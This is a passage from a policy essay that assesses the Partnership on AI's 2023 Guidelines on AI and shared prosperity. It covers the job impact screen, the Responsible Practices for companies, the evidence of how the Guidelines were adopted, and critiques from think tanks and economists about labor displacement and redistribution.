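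Job losses would come first in the mitigation plan, because they would be hard to undo in a city with few other employers. The company could reduce the workforce only as people leave, or shorten the working week without cutting pay. It could pay agents more for the harder cases and give them longer breaks. It could also let them ignore the drafts, which Bell's agents valued when they were allowed to do so.

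### Why opportunities don't offset risks

In the Job Impact Assessment, benefits to some people don't cancel out harms to others, so faster answers for a million shoppers don't make up for a lost job. The Partnership on AI rejected the idea of a "net benefit" to shared prosperity because the people who gain are usually not the people who lose. It based this rule on the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which state that a company's good works do "not offset a failure to respect human rights". The assessment's definition of severity and its priority for the most severe harms come from the same document.

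The UN principles only partly support the rule, because they apply to human rights. Some of the risk signals, such as discrimination, clearly involve those rights, but lower demand for call-center agents usually doesn't, because the right to work doesn't entitle anyone to a particular job. A better argument for the rule is that a company shouldn't balance the needs of different groups itself, because it would be deciding that other people should bear a loss from which it profits. The principles do accept that governments sometimes have to balance such needs.

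Under the no-offset rule, a company can still go ahead with a product that leaves some people worse off, but it should do something for those people.

The rule is still hard to combine with Korinek's method, which adds up gains and losses across the economy. The Partnership described the effect of AI on jobs as a "sum total" of changes and recommended Korinek's method for judging the severity of effects on wages and employment. The two approaches are compatible if a company uses the sums to measure each group's loss and never to offset it with another group's gain. Even then, a job lost in one city can disappear from the total when an employer in another city hires someone with the same skills.

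The Partnership also weighed gains against losses within individual signals. It was less concerned about a system eliminating core tasks if the system also created new tasks or brought broad benefits. It suggested calculating how much consumers gain for each job lost, and cited American tire tariffs that had cost consumers about $0.9 million for each job saved. It considered how large a gain would justify a lost job to be a political question, and held that the company owed the workers a mitigation plan whatever the answer.

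### How well it works as a screen

With a threshold this close to zero, almost every system will show some risk. A language model trained on internet text will usually trigger the signal for using data without consent or payment, even if the model only benefits workers afterwards. The low threshold also makes opportunities easy to find. According to the Partnership on AI, a system with no opportunity signals can't justify its risks, but this rule will rarely exclude a product because a vendor can nearly always point to some chance of a widespread benefit.

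A company can't use the results to rank two products. Counting the signals doesn't help, because they have no weights and several overlap. For example, software that monitors workers closely may also reduce their autonomy and satisfaction. It can therefore trigger three signals but do less damage than software that triggers only the signal for core tasks. An Australian report, *Ethical use of artificial intelligence in the workplace*, describes a scorecard that includes a rating based on the likelihood and consequences of risks to health and safety.

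Assessors could still disagree if they used scores, because they would have to estimate the scores too. Watkins (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, saw an advantage in not requiring one universal approach, because this leaves room for careful deliberation. That flexibility makes sense when a company and a union discuss a single system, but it is a problem for a regulator who has to treat many companies alike. This matters because the Partnership also suggested that governments build the assessment into official standards.

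The Partnership replies to such objections that the analysis is "not prescriptive". It expected people to use the signals mainly to prepare for discussions about a system and to find effects that need closer study. A low threshold is reasonable for this purpose, because missing a serious harm is worse than asking an unnecessary question. But a first screen is only useful if a more precise test can follow. Korinek's method can provide one for wages and employment if the company has the data. The Partnership named no equivalent for stress, autonomy or other aspects of job quality, although these make up the largest group of risk signals.

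A British procedure, the *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2023), avoids some of these problems by covering less. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research organization, published it three months before the Guidelines, and the UK's data protection regulator helped pay for the work. According to a case study on the British government's website, the procedure is meant for employers whose software makes or informs decisions about matters such as hiring, pay and discipline. The employer first considers whether a full assessment would be proportionate, a step that the Partnership's procedure lacks. A full assessment includes a technical audit that workers can examine, though IFOW doesn't specify how to choose a good auditor.

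IFOW also recommends a permanent forum in which managers and workers' representatives monitor the system and handle complaints. A later version, *GWAIA* (2024), prepares union representatives to carry out the process. The British procedure focuses on the employer's own workforce. In the call-center example, it could help the agents who have to use the new software, but not the agents at a competing call center who lose their jobs because of it.

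## What organizations were asked to do, what they did, and the objections

A company that finishes a Job Impact Assessment has a list of risks and some plans for reducing them. For the next step, the Guidelines offer 15 Responsible Practices for organizations that create AI and 17 for those that use it. The Partnership on AI called them "starter sets" and admitted that they rested partly on theories that nobody had yet applied. Many describe ordinary good conduct, such as testing for discrimination or letting a human overrule the system. A few would cost a company money or reduce its control.

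### The most demanding practices

The Partnership on AI asked companies that develop or use AI to commit publicly to disclosing severe risks to the labor market. Each company would decide what counts as severe, but it was asked to publish its threshold, explain the choice and name the outsiders it consulted. It could also choose a trigger based on money or capabilities and disclose every risk signal for any system that passes it. The Partnership suggested, only as an illustration, that a developer might disclose if it expects a system to return more than ten times the investment, or if it spent more than $1 million on computing power for training and on data enrichment. A company that uses AI could apply the same tenfold test. If it introduces many small systems, it could disclose once they have together cut costs or raised revenue by more than 5 percent.

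Financial triggers avoid arguments about severity, but they measure money rather than harm. The 5 percent test gives an odd result for Korinek's fast-food chain, whose robots cut annual costs by 4.9 percent, from $7.2 billion to $6.85 billion. If the chain keeps its old price, it stays just under the limit after cutting 20,000 restaurant jobs. If it lowers the price and hires 20,000 people again, its revenue rises 6.7 percent and it has to disclose.

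The Partnership asked organizations to give workers "genuine decision-making power" over a system from its design to its daily use. To use that power, workers need a jargon-free explanation of what the system can and can't do. If they find an unacceptable harm that nobody can fix and conclude that the project has to end, managers should take that view seriously, but workers don't get a veto. The Partnership didn't explain who decides when workers consider a harm unacceptable and managers disagree.

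The Partnership also asked employers that use AI to commit to neutrality toward unions, meaning that they don't campaign against employees who want to organize. It argued that many employers have so much power over their staff that they resemble "private governments", and that workers need a counterweight. Outsiders can check neutrality more easily than most of the other practices, because a company that hires consultants to defeat a union drive has plainly broken its promise.

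The practice on sharing productivity gains is mainly for employers, because they set pay and hours. Suppose a firm has revenue of $100 million, pays $50 million in wages and $30 million in other costs, and keeps $20 million as profit. AI then raises revenue to $110 million while other costs stay the same. If wages stay at half of revenue, they rise to $55 million and profit rises to $25 million. The Partnership asked developers not to make such sharing harder by building systems that reduce the skill jobs require and make workers easy to replace.

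Finally, the Guidelines ask developers to write the Responsible Practices into their sales and licensing contracts, and buyers to prefer vendors that follow them. Where workers have little legal protection, developers are asked to vet customers more strictly, restrict how customers may use the product, or block it in certain places. The Partnership wanted these restrictions to be narrow so that workers didn't lose access to useful tools. A contract could make the Guidelines enforceable without a new law, but only if the developer is willing to sue or drop a paying customer.

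### Suggested uses for governments and unions

Governments could build the assessment into official standards, risk management rules, and AI or labor law. Officials could also carry out assessments themselves, for example before offering a company tax breaks to move to their region. Early warning of job losses would help them plan for more unemployment claims and less revenue from taxes on wages.

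Unions could use the signals to examine a system before management buys it, and take ideas for collective agreements from the Responsible Practices. The Partnership also recommended using both to train union members and prepare positions on new laws. These uses depend less on an employer's goodwill, although a union still needs enough bargaining power to get its clauses accepted.

### Endorsements and evidence of use

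The published Guidelines carry 13 endorsements, twelve from individual members of the Steering Committee and one from United for Respect, a workers' group whose co-founder Andrea Dehlendorf sat on the committee. The endorsements are therefore little evidence of support beyond the people who guided the work.

United for Respect, one of the 13 endorsers, hoped to use the Guidelines with workers to evaluate corporate employers. Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI was pleased to help refine them and put them into practice, and Lama Nachman of Intel looked forward to helping test them. None of the endorsers committed a company to the Responsible Practices. Andrew Kortina, a co-founder of the payment service Venmo, didn't mention the Guidelines. He predicted that companies would find it easiest to profit from AI by cutting their workforce, and hoped that governments were considering how to redistribute the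 profits.

In her endorsement, Reema Nanavaty noted that more than 60 percent of the world's workers, and more than 90 percent in the Global South, work in the informal economy. The Guidelines, however, measure shared prosperity by formal jobs. The Partnership said it chose this measure so that a company couldn't offset lost formal jobs with new informal ones, but the measure largely misses income losses among informal workers such as street vendors and home-based garment workers.

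In 2023 the Partnership on AI also promised a library of use cases and "limited implementation collaborations" with organizations that wanted to try the Guidelines. Its program overview lists no library, pilot, completed assessment or second version. Companies may have done assessments privately, but outsiders can't learn from those whether the tool works.

There is clearer evidence that companies have used other work by the Partnership. According to the Partnership, OpenAI cited Bell's study of frontline workers in the system card for GPT-4, a document on the model's risks, and Google DeepMind followed the Partnership's data enrichment practices when developing Gemini 1.0. Neither case is evidence that a company used the Guidelines, and OpenAI released GPT-4 three months before they came out.

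### The Department of Labor's principles

The Partnership's main claim of influence on policy, which it has made repeatedly, is that the U.S. Department of Labor used the Guidelines as a "north star" for its 2024 principles on AI at work. But the department's *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Well-being* does not mention the Guidelines. Its only link to the Partnership leads to Bell's study, and "North Star" is the department's label for its own first principle, worker empowerment. The department credited input from unions, employers, developers, researchers and public listening sessions.

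Rebecca Finlay, the Partnership's chief executive, said that the U.S. Department of Labor had built on the Guidelines. The department quoted her in a press release, *Acting Secretary Su unveils Artificial Intelligence Best Practices to improve job quality* (2024), alongside praise from Microsoft and the AFL-CIO.

The two documents have a lot in common, including worker involvement from the design stage, predictable schedules and decent conditions for people who label data. The U.S. Department of Labor was stricter about audits, which it wanted independent auditors to conduct and companies to make public. It asked less of employers on sharing gains and on unions. It said employers that profit from AI "can consider" how workers might share the benefits. It asked employers to bargain in good faith with existing unions and not use AI to hinder organizing, but it didn't ask them to stay neutral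 toward unions in general. An employer could commit to the principles without adopting any of the best practices. The overlap makes some influence plausible, especially through Bell's research, but it doesn't show that the department adopted the Guidelines.

The principles were never binding, and their later status is unclear. Law360, a legal news service, reported that the department withdrew them in January 2025 after President Trump ordered a review of his predecessor's AI policies. In April, Capezza, Piercey and colleagues (2025), writing for the law firm Mintz, still counted them among the guidance that remained.

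### What companies and the Partnership did by 2026

AI companies have begun to publish research on jobs, though it differs from what the Guidelines requested. In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which models how AI could change wages, unemployment and workers' share of income across the whole economy up to 2030. Such scenarios help governments plan, but they don't identify which workers a particular product may harm or what its developer will do for them.

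Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other employers also backed a $500 million coalition to test whether companies can retrain workers instead of laying them off, according to Allwork.Space's *Major Employers Launch $500M Coalition To Keep Workers Employed* (2026). Retraining may help people whose jobs change, but the Guidelines were meant to be used earlier, while a developer can still change the product.

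The Partnership continued to promote worker involvement. In the Partnership article *AI is Reshaping our Jobs*, Khan (2025) criticized companies for choosing workplace AI solely by what the tools can do. She appealed to their self-interest, citing a Wharton report that found productivity gains depend on employees' willingness to use the tools.

### The incentive to cut labor costs

A company that follows the more expensive practices may lose business to one that doesn't. Suppose two vendors sell software that saves a call center $1 million a year in wages. One requires the call center to spend $300,000 of that on retraining and better pay, and the other doesn't. A manager under pressure to cut costs will buy from the second vendor, and the first will soon drop its requirement.

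Klinova's own analysis supports this objection, because she identified several pressures that a voluntary checklist has to compete with. In her handbook chapter on governing AI, which she summarized in 2023, she sorted the influences on AI into law, markets, social norms and the structure of the field, and found that all four matter. She pointed to the taxes, migration rules and benchmarks that favor automation, and to science fiction such as *Star Trek*, which encourages researchers to aim for a world where nobody has to work. Companies also have more influence over the field than universities do.

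The Partnership on AI acknowledged early on that, besides giving companies tools, it had to find a way to motivate them. It hoped for pressure from investors and consumers, although it described consumer attention to such matters as "spotty". In its defense, it argued that measurement had to come first, as with carbon emissions.

That defense is reasonable for practices that cost little. Asking call-center agents which tasks they would like to hand over may produce better software, and researchers could adopt new benchmarks without giving up any revenue. But guidance alone is unlikely to change a customer's decision to buy a product mainly to reduce its wage bill. The Partnership's suggestions for how unions and governments could use the guidance are more promising in such cases, because a collective agreement or a law can bind an employer.

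Some critics doubt that anyone can steer AI toward helping workers. The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, objected that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson had not made clear what the term meant. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a blog post from a free-market think tank, adds that technology's effects depend on millions of business decisions that Washington can't plan. The Partnership's definition of a complement is clear enough to answer Gans's objection. Predicting AI's effects remains a problem, and Klinova called the objection about prediction "well-founded". She replied that existing policies already push AI toward saving labor, so leaving them alone also steers it. This is a good argument for changing taxes and migration rules, but it doesn't make the effects of a single product easier to predict.

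### Employers' power

The Economic Policy Institute, a pro-labor American think tank, thinks the debate about AI distracts from the main problem, which is that employers have too much power. It blames slow wage growth since 1979 on policies that weakened unions, let the minimum wage stagnate and tolerated high unemployment. In the late 1990s, the internet spread quickly and productivity growth rose sharply, yet typical workers got healthy raises because unemployment was low. The institute concluded that few policies aimed specifically at AI would help workers much.

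It gave an example from the mid-2010s, when many employers used software that automatically rejected applicants who had been out of work for six months. Some people proposed banning the practice. A ban might have helped one unemployed person get a job, but another would have missed out because there were too few jobs. More spending in the economy would have created jobs for both.

The institute's position overlaps with the Guidelines. It supports AI clauses in collective agreements, and the Partnership recommends union neutrality and a say for workers. Even a stronger union has to know what to ask for when an employer wants to install new software. The two differ mainly over what governments should do first. The institute has a strong case for the United States, but stronger American unions would do less for a call-center agent in Manila who loses work to American software. The institute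 also relied on the history of earlier technologies and accepted that AI might turn out differently. Its president, Heidi Shierholz, now sits on the committee for the Partnership's new program.

### Automation and living standards

*Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, defends the kind of AI that the initiative worried about. It criticizes the 2026 paper by Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, but much of its argument also applies to the Guidelines. It argues that living standards rise largely because people learn to do old tasks with less labor. Tractors, for example, put farm workers out of work, and society became richer because those workers could produce something else. ITIF wants governments to help displaced workers with training and adjustment policies, and warns that a country that holds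 back automation will lose investment and jobs to others.

It cited official US figures on people who had lost a job they had held for at least three years. About 66 percent of them had found new work, as had 74.5 percent of those aged 25 to 54. Most of those working full-time again earned at least as much as before. The figures are less reassuring about pay than about finding work, because the earnings comparison excludes people who were still out of work or had found only part-time jobs. They also don't separate workers displaced by technology from those who lost their jobs for other reasons.

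ITIF also argued that many jobs are not worth protecting, citing a study of taxi drivers in Cameroon in which just over 73 percent had suffered low back pain in the past year and nearly 66 percent were dissatisfied with their work. Self-driving cars would spare the drivers this pain, but the drivers would still need an income, and good alternatives may be scarce.

Acemoglu and colleagues' argument was narrower than ITIF suggested. They argued that firms invest too little in AI that helps workers because of poor incentives, the lasting influence of earlier choices and an ideology that favors automation. They didn't deny that automation can be useful, and the benefits of tractors don't settle whether today's market produces too much of it. Among other changes, they proposed reforming taxes, enforcing antitrust law and giving workers legal rights over their expertise.

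ITIF's argument is more damaging to one of the Responsible Practices, under which developers should build AI that complements workers rather than substitutes for them. In it, the Partnership on AI refers to its threshold for core tasks but makes no exception for large productivity gains. A developer who followed the practice literally would have to reject the tractor, although the initiative's own economists accept that automation can benefit workers if it makes production much cheaper.

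### If much paid work disappears

The 2023 Guidelines depend on people continuing to earn their living by working. If AI could do most jobs for less than a person needs to live on, better product choices could not keep wages up for long, and most income would go to the owners of AI. Taxing and sharing that income would then matter more than protecting jobs. The Guidelines left redistribution aside despite its possible long-term importance, and the Partnership on AI had also questioned whether a worldwide basic income was feasible.

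Klinova gave political reasons for concentrating on jobs. People who grow rich from new technology have rarely shared their gains willingly, and redistribution has often followed long and brutal struggles. Because tax revenue rarely crosses borders, she feared that good jobs would disappear long before poorer countries had another source of income. This is a strong reason to protect jobs in the meantime. But companies that won't willingly share their profits are also unlikely to give them up voluntarily to preserve jobs.

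The evidence from 2026 doesn't yet show how urgent redistribution is. American employers named AI as the leading reason for job cuts in every month from January through June. According to the Partnership on AI, they attributed more than 100,000 layoffs to it in that period, nearly double the total for 2025. Some employers may be using AI as an excuse after hiring too many people during the pandemic, but the count leaves out reduced hiring.

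Forecasts also differ widely. In the mildest of the three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. Most people would then still live on their wages, and the design of AI products would matter a great deal to them. The second scenario assumes substantial change and the third assumes extreme change. The closer the economy comes to the extreme scenario, the less guidelines about jobs can achieve on their own.

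The Partnership's new program has already moved toward redistribution. The Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026) describes the program's July 2026 workshop, which brought together 46 people, about a third from industry. Participants discussing the United States favored taxing wealth created by AI, extending collective bargaining and offering public services that don't depend on having a job. Those discussing other countries supported rules that would require impact assessments and worker protections when governments buy AI. Suppliers would then need an assessment to win a contract, which is a stronger incentive than the 2023 Guidelines could offer.

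Participants disagreed about how to tax AI wealth, and some opposed government ownership stakes in leading AI companies. Many doubted that their proposals would be enough if AI progressed quickly and jobs disappeared faster than new ones appeared.
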